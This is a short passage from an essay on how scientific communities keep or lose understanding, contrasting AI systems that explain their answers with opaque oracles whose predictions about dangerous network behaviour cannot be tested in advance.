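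A community can lose its understanding if it doesn't maintain it. Some mathematicians worried that the experts on the classification would die before anyone had written a shorter and clearer proof. In the experiment by Brinkmann and colleagues, six of the 15 groups lost the machines' strategy within a few generations, even though the strategy can be stated in one sentence.

An AI system could preserve a much longer explanation and answer questions about it. If people can follow and test each answer, the community still understands the explanation. Otherwise, the system is closer to an oracle that Krenn and Champion imagine, which correctly predicts the result of every particle physics experiment. They say scientists would still want to know how it reached its predictions.

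An AI oracle might be enough for someone who only wants a warning before a network misbehaves. A blind person can safely rely on a guide dog without knowing how it decides when to stop, because trainers have tested the dog on similar streets. But nobody can test an oracle this way on dangerous behaviour that no network has yet shown.
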